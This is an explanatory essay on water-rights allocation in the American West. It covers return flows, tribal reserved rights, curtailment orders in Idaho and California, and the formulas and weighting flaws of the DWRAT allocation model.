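Return flow, the water that runs back to the river after use, complicates every trade. Suppose an upstream farm consumes 60 percent of the water it diverts. A downstream user who pays the farm to leave an acre-foot in the river gains only 0.6 of an acre-foot, because the rest would have come back anyway. Howe and colleagues show that the two users can allow for this in the price, but a third user who relied on the return flow is not part of the deal. The no-injury rule covers permanent sales, but Colorado's water courts generally did not intervene in short-term rentals.

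Economists and lawyers have long disagreed about whether such problems are incidental. In a 1962 exchange, the law dean Frank Trelease tended to think that prior appropriation was sound and needed only minor changes. Gaffney (1962) replied in *Water Law and Economic Transfers of Water* that many of the losses were inherent in the doctrine's central idea.

Blumberg's work partly supports Gaffney. In one example, a senior user may divert 250 units and a junior user 200, the upstream user returns a quarter of what it diverts, and the river carries 300. If the senior is upstream, it takes 250 and returns 62.5, which leaves 112.5 for the junior. If the senior is downstream, the junior can take only 66.7, because anything more would leave the senior short. With the same claims and the same river, the two users together divert 362.5 units in the first case and 316.7 in the second.

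Blumberg then simulated rivers with 3 to 36 users, drawing 15,000 random water supplies for each number of users. The program shuffled the users' positions, ranks, return flows and the value they got from water. It compared date order with equal sharing and with unequal shares that favored senior users. Without trade, both forms of sharing produced more value on average than date order, and the gap grew with the number of users. With a perfect and costless market, the averages were almost identical. But users had to trade nearly twice as much water under date order as under equal sharing, which is a serious drawback if each sale is as costly as Hagerty found.

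In 17.5 percent of the simulations, equal sharing without any trade beat date order with perfect trade. This result depends partly on how the model defines a trade. The volume bought must equal the volume sold, so when a downstream senior sells to someone upstream, nobody can use the extra water that then flows back. In a better-designed market, that water could be sold too. Blumberg calls the model's numbers somewhat arbitrary. The model also leaves out investment, where the evidence for date order is strongest. Because it assigns ranks at random, it cannot show whether real seniors tend to have the better land.

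Some evidence suggests that sharing can also encourage investment. Farmers in some irrigation districts pool their rights and divide the water by shares. Blumberg cites research by Ji and Cobourn (2018), who compared these districts with areas of similar priority but no sharing. Farmers in the districts planted more of their land with valuable, drought-sensitive crops, and their profits were 6 percent higher on average. The pooled rights keep their dates, so the group still has priority over outsiders with later rights, while its members share the risk of shortage.

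Howe and colleagues describe how the Northern Colorado Water Conservancy District, which distributes water from a federal project, avoids the return-flow problem by keeping ownership of the return flows. No neighbor has a right to the runoff that a sale might reduce, so members can sell or rent their allotments to anyone within the district, subject to the board's approval. This made irrigation very efficient and gave new towns and industries a ready supply of water. The solution relied on a new project with its own reservoirs and canals, and it would be hard to impose on a river where people already own rights that depend on one another's runoff.

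### Who counted as first

In *The Colorado Doctrine*, David Schorr argues that fairness shaped western water law more than efficiency did. According to *Rocky Mountain Water Markets*, a critical review of the book in Law & Liberty, Schorr thinks settlers feared monopoly and wrote their rules to prevent it. On this reading, the rules against speculation were also a way to spread water among the people who would use it.

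The reviewer objects that Schorr never defines distributive justice, which makes the theory hard to test. Limiting miners to small claims that they had to work also made economic sense, because western regions were competing for settlers and needed many people searching for ore and good land. Every entirely dry mining district adopted prior appropriation, and no entirely wet one did, so the reviewer asks whether miners in the dry and wet districts had different ideas of fairness. This is a good argument about why people wanted to move water away from streams, but it doesn't explain why they limited how much one person could hold. The fairness and efficiency theories predict much the same limits, so the limits alone can't show which theory is right.

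Schorr may be right that the settlers were fair to one another, but Elwood Mead, an engineer who had run Wyoming's water administration, complained in *Irrigation Institutions* (1903) that they had left out the public. He compared the system to two people suing each other over property that belongs to a third. Irrigators went to court to settle which of them had come first, and the public, which owned the river, took no part.

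Later critics ask who could qualify as first. Cantor, Bui and colleagues put "first" in quotation marks in *Working (around/within/against) prior appropriation* because Indigenous communities had diverted western rivers for centuries before the miners came. The law treated white settlers of the 1800s as the first users. It also generally tied water rights to land, which people of color often could not own. Leonard and Libecap's account of the economic gains begins after native claims "had been swept aside". Their estimates measure irrigation works and income, so they leave out what the displaced communities lost.

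This history also weakens the comparison between a queue and a lottery, because the government had removed some people from the line.

### A claim older than the list

Federal law eventually recognized some of the missing claims. The Fort Belknap Reservation in Montana dates from an 1888 agreement between the United States and the Gros Ventre and Assiniboine tribes. Settlers upstream diverted the Milk River and argued that they had put the water to use first. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the agreement had reserved water along with the land, which was of little use for farming without irrigation. A reserved right ranks from the date the reservation was created, even if the tribe starts using the water much later, and the tribe does not lose the right by leaving the water unused. Many reservations are older than the farms and towns around them, so their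 rights rank ahead of those users' rights.

Cantor and colleagues write that tribes have struggled to secure their water in practice, even after winning the right to it. Some Indigenous activists refuse water settlements altogether because they reject the system the settlements would place them in. Until a court or settlement sets the amount, a tribe's claim has an early date but no quantity, so officials cannot include it in a ranking.

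The next table adds a tribal right to the four-user river from the previous section. The right is for 30 cfs and dates from 1868, but a court has only now recognized it. As before, the users consume all the water they divert.

| Right | River at 100, before | River at 100, after | River at 70, before | River at 70, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribe, 1868 (30) | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Ranch, 1872 (20) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
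| Irrigation district, 1890 (40) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Factory, 1925 (15) | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Town, 1960 (25) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone else drops one rank, but the losses are unequal. At 100 cfs, which used to be enough for everybody, the town now gets nothing, while the ranch loses no water until the river falls below 50 cfs. If the users shared the river pro rata, the late claim would reduce each user's water by 23 percent. Under strict priority, correcting an omission therefore does the most harm to the lowest-ranked users, who may have had no part in it. The town had relied on a list that looked complete, while the tribe, missing from that list, had gone without water it was already entitled to.

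An AI allocator working from that list would have made the same mistake without breaking any rule, because it would have treated a missing record as the absence of a claim. An audit that compared its decisions with the list would have found nothing wrong, and more data on the recorded users would not have helped. Waiting lists can have the same fault, since they show when each person joined but not who should have been on the list earlier. John and Millum cite critics who argue that time spent waiting tends to track social privilege, as it would if some patients reached a specialist years before others who were equally ill.

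A designer can at least make the register distinguish between people who have no right and people whose right hasn't been measured. The allocator could then reserve some water for unmeasured rights, or warn junior rights holders that their rank is provisional before they build anything. Both steps get harder with delay, because every year more people invest relying on the incomplete list, and protecting their investment becomes another reason not to correct it.

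## Curtailment: turning a ranking into orders to stop

A complete list of rights shows only who comes before whom. An agency still has to decide how far down the list the water will reach on a given day. It estimates supply and demand, works out which streams and wells affect one another, and finds a cut-off date. It then orders everyone whose right is later than that date to stop taking water, grants exceptions, and deals with people who keep pumping.

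### How Idaho arrived at March 31, 1954

In southern Idaho, farmers who pump from the Eastern Snake Plain Aquifer reduce the flow of the Snake River, which feeds canals with older rights. Since 2005 the state has managed the two sources as one. The Surface Water Coalition, a group of seven irrigation districts and canal companies, has a standing call against the junior pumpers, and each year the state calculates how much water the coalition's members lose to the pumping.

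The Idaho Department of Water Resources' *Order Revising April 2024 Forecast Supply and Amending Curtailment Order* (2024) explains how the department calculates demand and supply. To estimate demand, the department takes the amount of water the crops would use if fully watered and subtracts useful rainfall. It divides the result by the canal system's efficiency, since much of the water a canal diverts never reaches a crop. For future months, it assumes the same demand as in 2018. Supply is the river water a member has already taken, plus a forecast for the rest of the season, plus the member's share of reservoir storage. The forecast comes from formulas fitted to past years. The formula for the Twin Falls Canal Company uses the snow at a single mountain station, the river's flow so far and the discharge of one creek.

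In April 2024 these calculations showed Twin Falls 74,100 acre-feet short and the other six members with enough. The department then used a computer model of the aquifer to find a cut-off date. It calculated that an extra 74,100 acre-feet would reach the river between May 1 and September 30 if everyone with a right later than March 31, 1954, stopped pumping.

Pumpers with later rights could continue under an approved mitigation plan, which commits them to make up the canals' loss, for example by delivering stored water. On May 30 the director found that six groundwater districts had fallen short of their plans, and ordered their junior users to stop pumping. The department's *IDWR Director issues curtailment order for 6 groundwater districts* (2024) reported that the order affected about 6,400 rights. It covered some 500,000 acres, roughly a quarter of the irrigated land in southeastern Idaho,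 according to Water Politics' *In Idaho, Water Shortages Pit Farmers Against One Another*. One farmer told the Lewiston Tribune (2024) that she would be able to water about 80 of her 7,000 acres.

Spread over 500,000 acres, 74,100 acre-feet is less than two inches of water. The crops would have needed far more, but groundwater moves slowly and the model counted only what would reach the river by the end of September. A critic in Capital Press objected that farmers had to abandon fields they had already planted and fertilized, and that the state's method did not account for whether the water was put to reasonable use.

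The two sides settled on June 20, three weeks after the order. The department's *Settlement reached between SWC and groundwater users* (2024) adds that they agreed to negotiate a new mitigation plan by the end of the year.

### What the July recalculation showed

On July 17 the department repeated the calculation with three months of real data, and the predicted shortfall dropped from 74,100 acre-feet to 6,800. The spring had been drier than average, but the coalition's calculated demand from April to June was 7 percent below the 2018 baseline used for the April figure, which probably explains part of the change.

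The new shortfall was the difference between the 1,107,346 acre-feet Twin Falls needed and the 1,100,579 it could expect. The supply figure included a forecast of 436,235 acre-feet of river water for July through October, so an error of 1.6 percent in that forecast could have erased the shortfall or doubled it. The order gives a single figure with no range.

Together, the other six members expected about 964,000 acre-feet more than they needed. That surplus did not offset the shortfall at Twin Falls, because the method compares each member's supply with its own demand. This makes sense because each member owns its stored water separately and can keep some of it for the next year. But if the department had treated the coalition as one user, it would have found no shortage.

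The department lifted the curtailment after a new run of the aquifer model showed that the pumping reductions already made would add more than 6,800 acre-feet to the river by the end of September. This run assumed that every junior pumper had either stopped or put an equal amount of water back into the aquifer. The director acknowledged in a footnote that some had delivered stored water to the canals instead, so the river would gain less than the model showed. The director considered it unfair to correct for this, because doing so would have moved the cut-off to an earlier date and shut off older wells that no mitigation plan protected. This may well have been the right decision, but someone who saw only the model's output would not have known that it depended on a judgment about fairness.

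### Bad gauges and missing records

Supply estimates can be wrong even when they measure current flow rather than forecast it. On the Scott River, near the Shasta in northern California, the state sets a minimum flow for salmon and cuts off diverters when the river falls below it. In July 2025 the gauge at Fort Jones read below that month's minimum of 50 cfs, and the State Water Resources Control Board reinstated its curtailments. Local people doubted the reading, and the U.S. Geological Survey, which runs the gauge, revised it upward after the local watermaster took measurements by hand. The board suspended all the curtailments on July 22, two days after reinstating them, according to its *Scott River Watershed Curtailment Orders and Addendums for 2025 Scott-Shasta Emergency Regulations*. In May 2026, the board's *Scott River Watershed* notice again reported that field measurements had changed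 the gauge's readings.

Demand is harder to observe, because it depends on what thousands of people do on their own land. Green Nylen and colleagues describe a California system of more than 45,000 rights, with records partly on paper and diversion figures that are often out of date or wrong. A river may also carry water released from storage upstream for a particular buyer, which no one else along the way is allowed to take.

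The board had to work with such records in the drought of 2012–16. In 2014 it adopted an emergency regulation for Mill, Deer and Antelope creeks, three salmon streams in the Sacramento Valley, that required officials to issue their orders by priority when they could satisfy only some diverters (State Water Resources Control Board, 2014). Late in the drought the board paid for research at the University of California, Davis, on calculating curtailments more formally. Lund, Lord and colleagues built spreadsheet models of four river basins, the largest of which, the Sacramento, had 4,282 right-holders in 769 smaller basins. The board did not use the models during the drought.

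The researchers found that the errors were not spread evenly, which matters for any allocator that works from estimates. Errors tended to matter more in the upper watersheds, where streams are small and a given mistake is a larger share of the flow. Two users with the same priority date can therefore run different risks of a mistaken order because of where they live. The researchers also noticed that officials facing so much uncertainty were reluctant to order curtailments. That reluctance leaves the shortage with senior users and the fish, though it may look cautious. A program can include a safety margin, but the margin also has to favor someone.

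### Where the connected area ends

A call can reach only the wells and streams that officials treat as connected to the senior user's supply. Idaho's legislature redrew the boundary of the Snake Plain's connected groundwater effective July 1, 2024, in the middle of the irrigation season. According to the Idaho department's *Order Regarding Mid-Season Change to Area of Common Ground Water Supply* (2024), the change brought 1,818 more groundwater rights under the coalition's call. The priority dates of those rights and the ground their owners pumped from had not changed.

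The new area included the basins of the Big and Little Lost Rivers. Users there had until November 1, 2025 to join or set up a mitigation plan, and many did not. A curtailment order took effect on November 21. In March 2026 officials began inspecting wells and later put red tags on some of them. The state eventually lifted that curtailment, but East Idaho News' *Curtailment order targets 924 groundwater rights across eastern Idaho* (2026) reported another order in May.

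Elsewhere on the plain, the 2024 negotiations produced a lasting plan late that year. In July 2025 the department predicted that Twin Falls would be 75,300 acre-feet short (*IDWR Director issues final curtailment order on July 25*, 2025), and the updated order set the cut-off at October 11, 1900. But East Idaho News' *2024 settlement agreement protects most Idaho water users from curtailment, state says* reports that the plan protected all groundwater district members. A farmer outside the districts with a right from 1901 therefore had to join one or stop pumping, even though a member with a right from 1990 could continue.

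The 2025 shortfall was almost the same as the one predicted in April 2024, yet the cut-off was more than 50 years earlier. The most likely reason is that by late July only about two months remained for the saved water to seep through to the river, so many more wells had to close to deliver the same amount.

### Orders that come late

Green Nylen and colleagues found that conditions in the Shasta basin justified curtailment from April 2021, but the board did not order it until September. Its main tool was an emergency regulation, which state law allowed only in a critically dry year that followed at least two dry years, or after the governor had declared a drought emergency. Since 2021 was only the second dry year, the board had to wait for the governor's declaration.

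Procedure caused the rest of the delay. In June the state's wildlife agency wrote to the board about minimum flows. The board published a draft regulation in July and adopted it on August 17, and it took effect on August 30. On September 10 the board sent orders to about 2,380 right-holders in the Scott and Shasta basins, according to a release carried by Maven's Notebook (2021). The Shasta's irrigation season runs from March to the end of October, so about three-quarters of it had passed by then. Junior diverters had been able to irrigate through the summer, which left less water for salmon and for any senior user downstream.

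Delay can also mean that junior users give up water that nobody receives. Dow Chemical first called on its Brazos River right in 2009, when the flow was too low for even its smallest pump. TCEQ, the Texas water agency, had never received such a call and took weeks to decide that Dow was entitled to the water. The Texas Tribune's *In Major Water Case, Win for Ranchers is Loss For Cities* (2016) reports that the suspensions that followed kept junior users, mostly farmers and ranchers, from about 46 billion gallons (141,000 acre-feet), but no additional water reached Dow's pumps.

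California has fixed the problem for two rivers. The California Legislature's *AB 263* (2025) keeps the Scott and Shasta emergency rules in force until 2031, or until the board adopts permanent flow requirements. The board can now act within days, so its orders also change often. According to its *Scott River and Shasta River Watersheds Emergency Regulation* page, the board reinstated all surface-water curtailments on the Scott on May 21, 2026, conditionally suspended them on May 27, and reinstated them on June 6. They were still in force in early July. On the Shasta, the board reinstated conditional curtailments for junior rights in mid-June.

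### Eight days on the Shasta

Curtailment also depends on users obeying the order. In August 2022, farmers and ranchers in the Shasta River Water Association, who share a single right from 1912, defied the Shasta order. They had thirsty cattle, shrinking stock ponds and bills for water and hay bought elsewhere. The association's president told reporters that they had said "To hell with it" and started the pumps. KQED's *New legislation means steep fines for Californians violating water orders* reports that the river's flow fell by nearly two-thirds in one day.

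Board staff went to the site and told the association to switch off the pumps. The members refused and kept pumping, for eight days in all, until they had as much water as they wanted. The board had no authority to shut the pumps down itself. It imposed the largest fine it could, $500 a day, which came to $4,000, or about $50 a member. Green Nylen and colleagues note that the water was worth much more than the fine.

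The Assembly Committee on Water, Parks, and Wildlife's *AB 460* (2023) describes an early version of a later bill on penalties, which would have let the board issue interim relief orders to stop a diversion before the case was over. The governor signed a stripped-down version in September 2024, according to Agri-Pulse's *A four-year push for water reforms ends with a stripped-down bill*. Violating a curtailment order can now cost up to $10,000 a day plus $2,500 for each acre-foot taken.

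CalMatters (2024) calculated that the Shasta ranchers could have faced more than $1.2 million in penalties under these rates, or about $15,000 each, which would probably have changed their minds. Only $80,000 of the total would have come from the daily fine, and the rest from the charge per acre-foot. To collect most of the penalty, the board has to know how much water the violators took, and its records of diversions are poor. Fines also come after the fish have already lost the water.

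### Two ways to spare drinking water

Most curtailment systems let some uses continue regardless of their priority date. Idaho's 2024 order did not apply to water used inside the home or to exempt domestic and livestock uses. California's rules for the Scott and Shasta go further by setting a protected minimum, a specific amount that is supplied before any ranking applies. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Minimum Human Health and Safety Needs*, anyone with a valid right may keep diverting up to 55 gallons per person per day for basic household needs. The diverter certifies that other sources have run out and that the strictest available conservation plan is in force, and does not have to wait for approval.

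If all 43,500 residents of Siskiyou County, where the two rivers run, each drew 55 gallons a day from the Shasta, they would take less than 4 cfs, a small amount compared with the river's summer minimum of 50 cfs for fish.

The same regulation covers water for power plants that the electricity grid depends on, for firefighting, and for trees whose death would create a fire risk to homes. It sets no fixed amount for these uses. The diverter must petition the board, estimate the quantity, explain what it is doing to use less and, for a power plant, provide evidence such as a letter from the grid operator. In an immediate emergency, the diverter can keep diverting while the petition is pending. A nonprofit can apply on behalf of a community that has no public water system, which helps people who might not know the exception exists.

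The rules do not settle what happens when household needs conflict with the minimum flow for fish. In the board's *Establishment of Minimum Instream Flow Requirements, Curtailment Authority, and Information Order Authority* (2024), a draft of the current regulation, the executive director decides after considering fish, people, livestock and the alternatives for each. This clause, which is very similar to one in the 2014 regulation, specifies who decides and what that person must consider, but it gives no ranking that could be programmed.

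Texas tried to protect cities with much looser wording. TCEQ's 2012 drought rules let its executive director decline to suspend a junior right because of "public health, safety, and welfare concerns". They set no limit per person, so the exemption could cover lawn watering as well as drinking water. The agency's commissioners required the cities and power plants on the Brazos to report their daily use and their efforts to find other water only after the director had exempted them.

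When the Texas Court of Appeals struck down these rules in 2015, it also rejected TCEQ's second argument, that the agency's general duty to protect the public allowed the exemption regardless of the drought statute. The court found that the provisions TCEQ cited concerned new permits or stated broad policy, and that none gave the agency general authority to suspend rights it had already issued. The Texas Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2016.

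A tighter rule, with a limit like California's 55 gallons, would probably have failed too, because the court objected to any departure from date order that the legislature had not authorized. California's regulators rely on the state constitution, under which no water right includes an unreasonable use, so their regulation lets people take the minimum even at the expense of more senior rights.

The states also differ on who pays. California's regulation does not compensate a senior user who loses water to the exception, though at 55 gallons per person the loss should usually be small. Texas's emergency transfers require the city to pay. But TCEQ has pointed out that only water suppliers can apply for these transfers, so a power plant cannot. It also noted that some places have no unclaimed water for an emergency permit. In 2021 it suggested that the legislature change the law.

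### One ranking, six divisions

The river from the earlier sections shows how much these choices matter. It carries 70 cfs. The town, which has the newest right, is now furthest upstream, followed by the factory, the irrigation district and the ranch, which has the oldest right. Each user still consumes all the water it takes, and the ranking is the same in every row.

| What the agency does | Town, 1960 (claims 25) | Factory, 1925 (claims 15) | District, 1890 (claims 40) | Ranch, 1872 (claims 20) | Left in river |
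|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates correctly and acts at once | 0 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Estimates the flow at 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Estimates the flow at 80 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Has not yet issued its orders | 25 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects 5 for the town's drinking water | 5 | 5 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Exempts the town completely | 25 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 0 |

Guessing too low deprives the factory of 10 cfs that no other user receives, while guessing too high deprives the ranch of the same amount, because users upstream have used the water before it gets there. Until the orders go out, people take what flows past them and the holder of the oldest right on the river gets nothing. The full exemption takes 25 cfs from the factory and the district together, five times as much as the drinking-water minimum.

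If a designer tells an AI allocator only to serve people by rank, whoever supplies the data and runs the system will make all of these choices. In Idaho, some of them appeared in a footnote about a computer model. The instructions also need to say which estimate to use, which way to lean when it is uncertain, how quickly to act, and how much of each exempt use to protect.

Publishing the answers also makes mistaken orders easier to correct, whatever notice and hearings the losers are owed. The Scott River's diverters got a mistaken order suspended in two days because they knew which gauge the board was reading and that the limit was 50 cfs. If the board had sent them only the result of a calculation, they could have objected that the river looked higher, but they would have had no specific number to challenge.

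## Water law written as an optimization program

The University of California, Davis, built spreadsheet models for the state's water board that express California's rules for sharing a river in drought as formulas a computer can solve. The models share a method called the Drought Water Rights Allocation Tool (DWRAT), which uses an estimate of the flow and a list of rights to calculate how much water each user may take. *Drought water right curtailment analysis for California's Eel River* (Lord, Magnuson-Skeels and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to that river. *Water rights curtailments for drought in California* (Lord, 2015), the thesis behind that paper, gives more of the results for individual rights.

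DWRAT uses linear programming, a method for finding the best set of quantities under fixed limits. The modeller names the unknowns, such as the amounts of water that two farms receive. Constraints limit these amounts, so if the river carries 10 units, the farms cannot take more than 10 in total. An objective function scores every permitted division, for example by total income when water earns $3 a unit on one farm and $2 on the other. The program is linear because its formulas only multiply each unknown by a fixed number and add the results, so a farm's last unit counts as much as its first. Software called a solver finds a permitted division with the best score.

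Other states had already modelled the allocation of water by date order. The Texas legislature ordered a model that goes through water rights from oldest to newest and gives each user what the river can still supply. CalSim, an older California model, assigns priorities to deliveries, river flows and reservoir storage. California needed to model both date order and the proportional sharing that riparian law requires, but Lord and colleagues found few published methods for proportional sharing.

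### Sharing among riparian users

DWRAT splits a basin into sub-basins and estimates the natural flow at the outlet of each, because a user can take only the water that reaches their stretch of river. One program divides the water among riparian users, who as a class rank ahead of everyone else. A second program divides what remains among appropriators.

In the formulas, i stands for a user and k for a sub-basin. User i normally uses uᵢ, and the program allocates them Aᵢ. The flow at the outlet of sub-basin k is vₖ. Part of that flow, eₖ, stays in the river for the environment, and another part, bₖ, is a safety margin called the buffer. The solver finds Pₖ, the fraction of normal use that riparian users in sub-basin k receive.

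| Riparian program | In words |
|---|---|
| Aᵢ = Pₖuᵢ | Riparian users in the same sub-basin all receive the same fraction of their normal use. |
| 0 ≤ Pₖ ≤ 1 | Nobody receives less than nothing or more than normal use. |
| Σ Aᵢ ≤ vₖ − eₖ − bₖ | Users in and above a sub-basin cannot together take more than the flow at its outlet, less the two reserved amounts. |
| Pⱼ ≤ Pₖ if j is upstream of k | Upstream users never receive a larger fraction than downstream users. |
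| Minimize α Σ wₖPₖ − Σ Aᵢ | Deliver as much water as possible, and spread the shortage evenly. |

The fourth line works in only one direction because users can let water flow downstream to their neighbours but cannot send it back up.

The objective subtracts total deliveries, so minimizing it maximizes deliveries. With that term alone, many allocations would be equally good, including some that supply downstream users in full and give upstream users nothing while water flows past them. The other term breaks such ties. Its weight wₖ is the share of all sub-basins that drain through k, so the penalty on a high fraction is greatest near the river's mouth. This pushes downstream fractions down, and the fourth constraint stops them from falling below upstream ones, so the fractions end up equal wherever the flow allows. The constant α has to be small, or evening out the shortage would take precedence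 over delivering water.

### Serving appropriators by rank

The appropriative program has no fractions. The solver chooses each Aᵢ directly, between zero and uᵢ, and the same limit on flow applies after subtracting what riparian users have received. Its objective is:

minimize Σ pᵢ(uᵢ − Aᵢ), where pᵢ = N − rank

The expression in brackets is a user's shortage. The program multiplies each user's shortage by a weight, the number of users (N) minus the user's rank, and adds up the results. With 11 users, each unit of shortage adds 10 to the total for the most senior user and 9 for the next.

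*Water Right Curtailment Analysis for California's Sacramento River* (Tweet, 2016) adds a protected minimum by requiring each Aᵢ to be at least the amount needed for public health and safety. If these minimums add up to more than the flow, the program has no solution.

Lord and colleagues tested both programs on an invented river with eight sub-basins and 11 users, who normally use 77 units of water. Each sub-basin contributes 7 units, and a fifth of the flow stays in the river, which leaves 44.8 units for the users. The first run treats all the users as riparian, and the second treats them as appropriators, with user 1 the most senior. For comparison, the table's last column shows what users would receive in order of rank if they all drew from one tank.

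| User | Normal use | Riparian program | Appropriative program | Rank without a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |

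Under the riparian program, most users receive 67 percent of their normal use. Users 4 and 11 receive 31 percent because they normally use 18 units between them and their shared headwater supplies only 5.6. User 10 gets 4.7 of its normal 7 units, and user 11 gets 3.1 of its normal 10. Under the appropriative program, users 10 and 11 get nothing.

User 3 ranks third but is still 2.4 units short. It is the only user on a small tributary that supplies 5.6 units, and shutting off junior users elsewhere would not help because their water cannot flow uphill. User 4 is in the same position. Allocating by rank without a map assigns these two users 4.8 units that could never reach them and takes those units from users 8 and 9.

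Normal use comes mostly from users' own reports, so under proportional sharing a user could get more water by overstating it. If user 10 reported 14 units instead of 7, the riparian program would allocate 8.0, more than the user needs, and six other users would drop from 67 to 57 percent of their normal use. Tweet mentions that State Water Resources Control Board staff check for this by comparing reported diversions with the area a user irrigates.

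### Where the weights fail

The formula above gives the last of 11 users a weight of 11 − 11 = 0. A shortage for that user adds nothing to the total, so the solver can return an answer that gives user 11 no water even when the river has enough for everyone. The zero weight made no difference in the example because the water ran out before user 11's turn. Tweet gives the weight as N − rank + 1, which gives the last user a weight of 1, and describes this as DWRAT's original formula. The missing 1 may therefore be an error in the published description rather than in the software.

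When users consume all the water they take, the size of the gaps between weights does not matter. Each unit can go to only one user, so any positive weights that fall with rank will reproduce the ranking.

Return flows change this, because the same unit of water can serve several users. Suppose five users have weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and there is one unit of water. User 1 is a farm whose crops would consume all of it. Downstream, user 2 is a mill that returns everything it takes, so user 3 can use the same unit. Giving the unit to the farm reduces the penalty by 4. Letting it flow to the mill and then user 3 reduces the penalty by 3 + 2 = 5, so the solver leaves the most senior user with nothing. Adding 1 to every weight does not help, because supplying the farm would then reduce the penalty by 5, and supplying the other two would reduce it by 7.

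Tweet found the same failure with a junior upstream of a senior. Four users each want one unit, the river carries one, and user 2 returns 70 percent of what it takes. If user 1 goes first, as the law requires, the total penalty is 5.80. If user 2 goes first, user 1 receives the 0.7 that flows back and the penalty is 4.06. The unlawful allocation also puts more water to use, 1.77 units instead of 1.1, which some people would prefer. Weighting users by rank makes seniors count for more, but enough use by juniors can still outweigh them, which strict priority never allows.

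One repair is to drop the weights and solve the problem rank by rank. The solver finds the most that user 1 can receive and fixes that amount as a constraint, then does the same for each user after that. The Texas model's loop follows the same idea. This method is slower because the Sacramento model, with 2,989 appropriators, would need that many runs instead of one.

The other repair is to compute weights that allow for return flows, using rules that Israel and Lund published in 1999. Where juniors are downstream, the senior's weight must exceed the combined weights of all those who could use the water in turn, with an allowance for what the senior returns. In the mill example, any weight above 5 for the farm is enough. Where a junior is upstream, the senior's weight must exceed the junior's weight divided by the fraction of its water that the junior consumes. User 2 in Tweet's example consumes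 30 percent, so it can use about 3.3 units for every unit that user 1 loses. User 2's new weight is 3.25, which divided by 0.3 is 10.83. Tweet adds a margin of 1 and gives user 1 a weight of 11.83. With the new weights, serving user 1 first has the lower penalty, at about 6.3 against 6.6.

These weights can become enormous. Tweet simplified the downstream rule by assuming that everyone below a senior returns all their water. Under that assumption, if users on a single stream were in order of seniority from top to bottom and each returned an eighth of what they took, every weight would be nearly double the next one down. After 60 ranks, the largest would be more than ten thousand trillion times the smallest. Tweet warns that large weights can keep the solver from finding a solution.

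The riparian objective also has a weakness, because its published limit on α, the smallest value of wₖ divided by upstream demand, changes with the units used to measure water. If riparian users in one sub-basin need 0.1 units in total, the limit is 10, and α = 5 is acceptable. But the program would then minimize 5P − 0.1P, which is lowest at P = 0, so nobody would receive any water however full the river was. A much smaller α avoids the problem.

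Some errors came from the software rather than the formulas. Tweet's run for August 2015 cut some riparian users on the Sacramento to zero in 213 of 768 sub-basins, although water was available. Laird (2018), in *Drought Water Rights Allocation Tool*, rewrote the program in Python, reran the same month, and counted 23 sub-basins where the old version had wrongly cut users off. The new version did not make the error, but Laird never found its exact cause. Tweet had spotted it because riparian users share whatever water there is, so none should get zero beside a flowing stream. A wrongful cut to a junior appropriator would have looked like an ordinary curtailment.

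### A margin for bad forecasts

The buffer bₖ allows for errors in the forecast. Lord and colleagues distinguish two mistakes. A false promise tells users that they can take their full amount when the river will not supply it. A false curtailment stops users who could have taken water. Let C(Q) be the number of users whom the program cuts when the flow is Q. If the forecast is F, the buffer is B and the flow that arrives is Q, then:

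- false promises = C(Q) − C(F − B), or zero if that is negative
- false curtailments = C(F − B) − C(Q), or zero if that is negative

The researchers tried this on the invented river, now with five riparian users and 11 appropriators. They set the forecast at 60 units and let the actual flow vary around it with a standard deviation of 30. Without a buffer, they expected an average of 1.1 false promises and 2.6 false curtailments. A larger buffer reduces false promises but increases false curtailments. At a buffer of 40, only 20 units remain to allocate, less than the 27 that the riparian users normally take, so the program cuts every user's water.

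Of the buffers tested, a buffer of zero gave the fewest total mistakes. The tests did not include negative buffers, which promise more water than the forecast. The count also treats all mistakes equally, so a riparian user who is 1 percent short counts as one mistake, the same as an appropriator who gets nothing.

Underestimating the flow leads to needless cuts, mostly to junior users, while overestimating it leaves fish and downstream users short of water, regardless of the users' seniority. A buffer therefore protects senior users and the environment at the expense of junior users, and a negative buffer does the opposite.

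A designer could set the buffer by comparing the harms, as a shop does when it decides how much to stock. Suppose promising a unit that never arrives does three times as much harm as needlessly withholding one. The best amount to promise is then the flow the river has a one-in-four chance of falling below, which is about 40 units in this example, so the buffer should be 20. If the harms were equal, the best buffer would be zero. The three-to-one ratio is the only number in this calculation that can't come from flow records, and juniors and seniors would have good reason to disagree about it.

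### One day on the Eel River

In 2014, the board generally compared supply and demand for a whole basin. Tweet shows how this can cut off a junior needlessly. Suppose a senior who wants 11 units is on a tributary that carries 1, and a junior who wants 10 is on the main river, which carries 11 at its outlet. Officials who look only at the outlet would cut off the junior to supply the senior. The senior would still get only 1 unit, and the other 10 would flow away unused.

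On June 30, 2014, the board ordered holders of post-1914 rights, which require a state permit, to stop diverting from the main Eel River in northern California, its North Fork and the Van Duzen River. It made exceptions for public health and for uses that consume no water. Lord and colleagues later ran DWRAT for the same day, with no buffer. It cut 126 of the 419 active rights in the basin, and the holders it cut were often not the ones the board had ordered to stop.

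| Type of right | Active that day | Board's order | Cut by DWRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riparian | 158 | None cut | 46 |
| Pre-1914 appropriative | 25 | None cut | 6 |
| Post-1914 appropriative | 236 | All cut on the named streams, with exceptions | About 74 |

(The paper prints 120 for the last figure, but its own total and percentage both imply about 74.)

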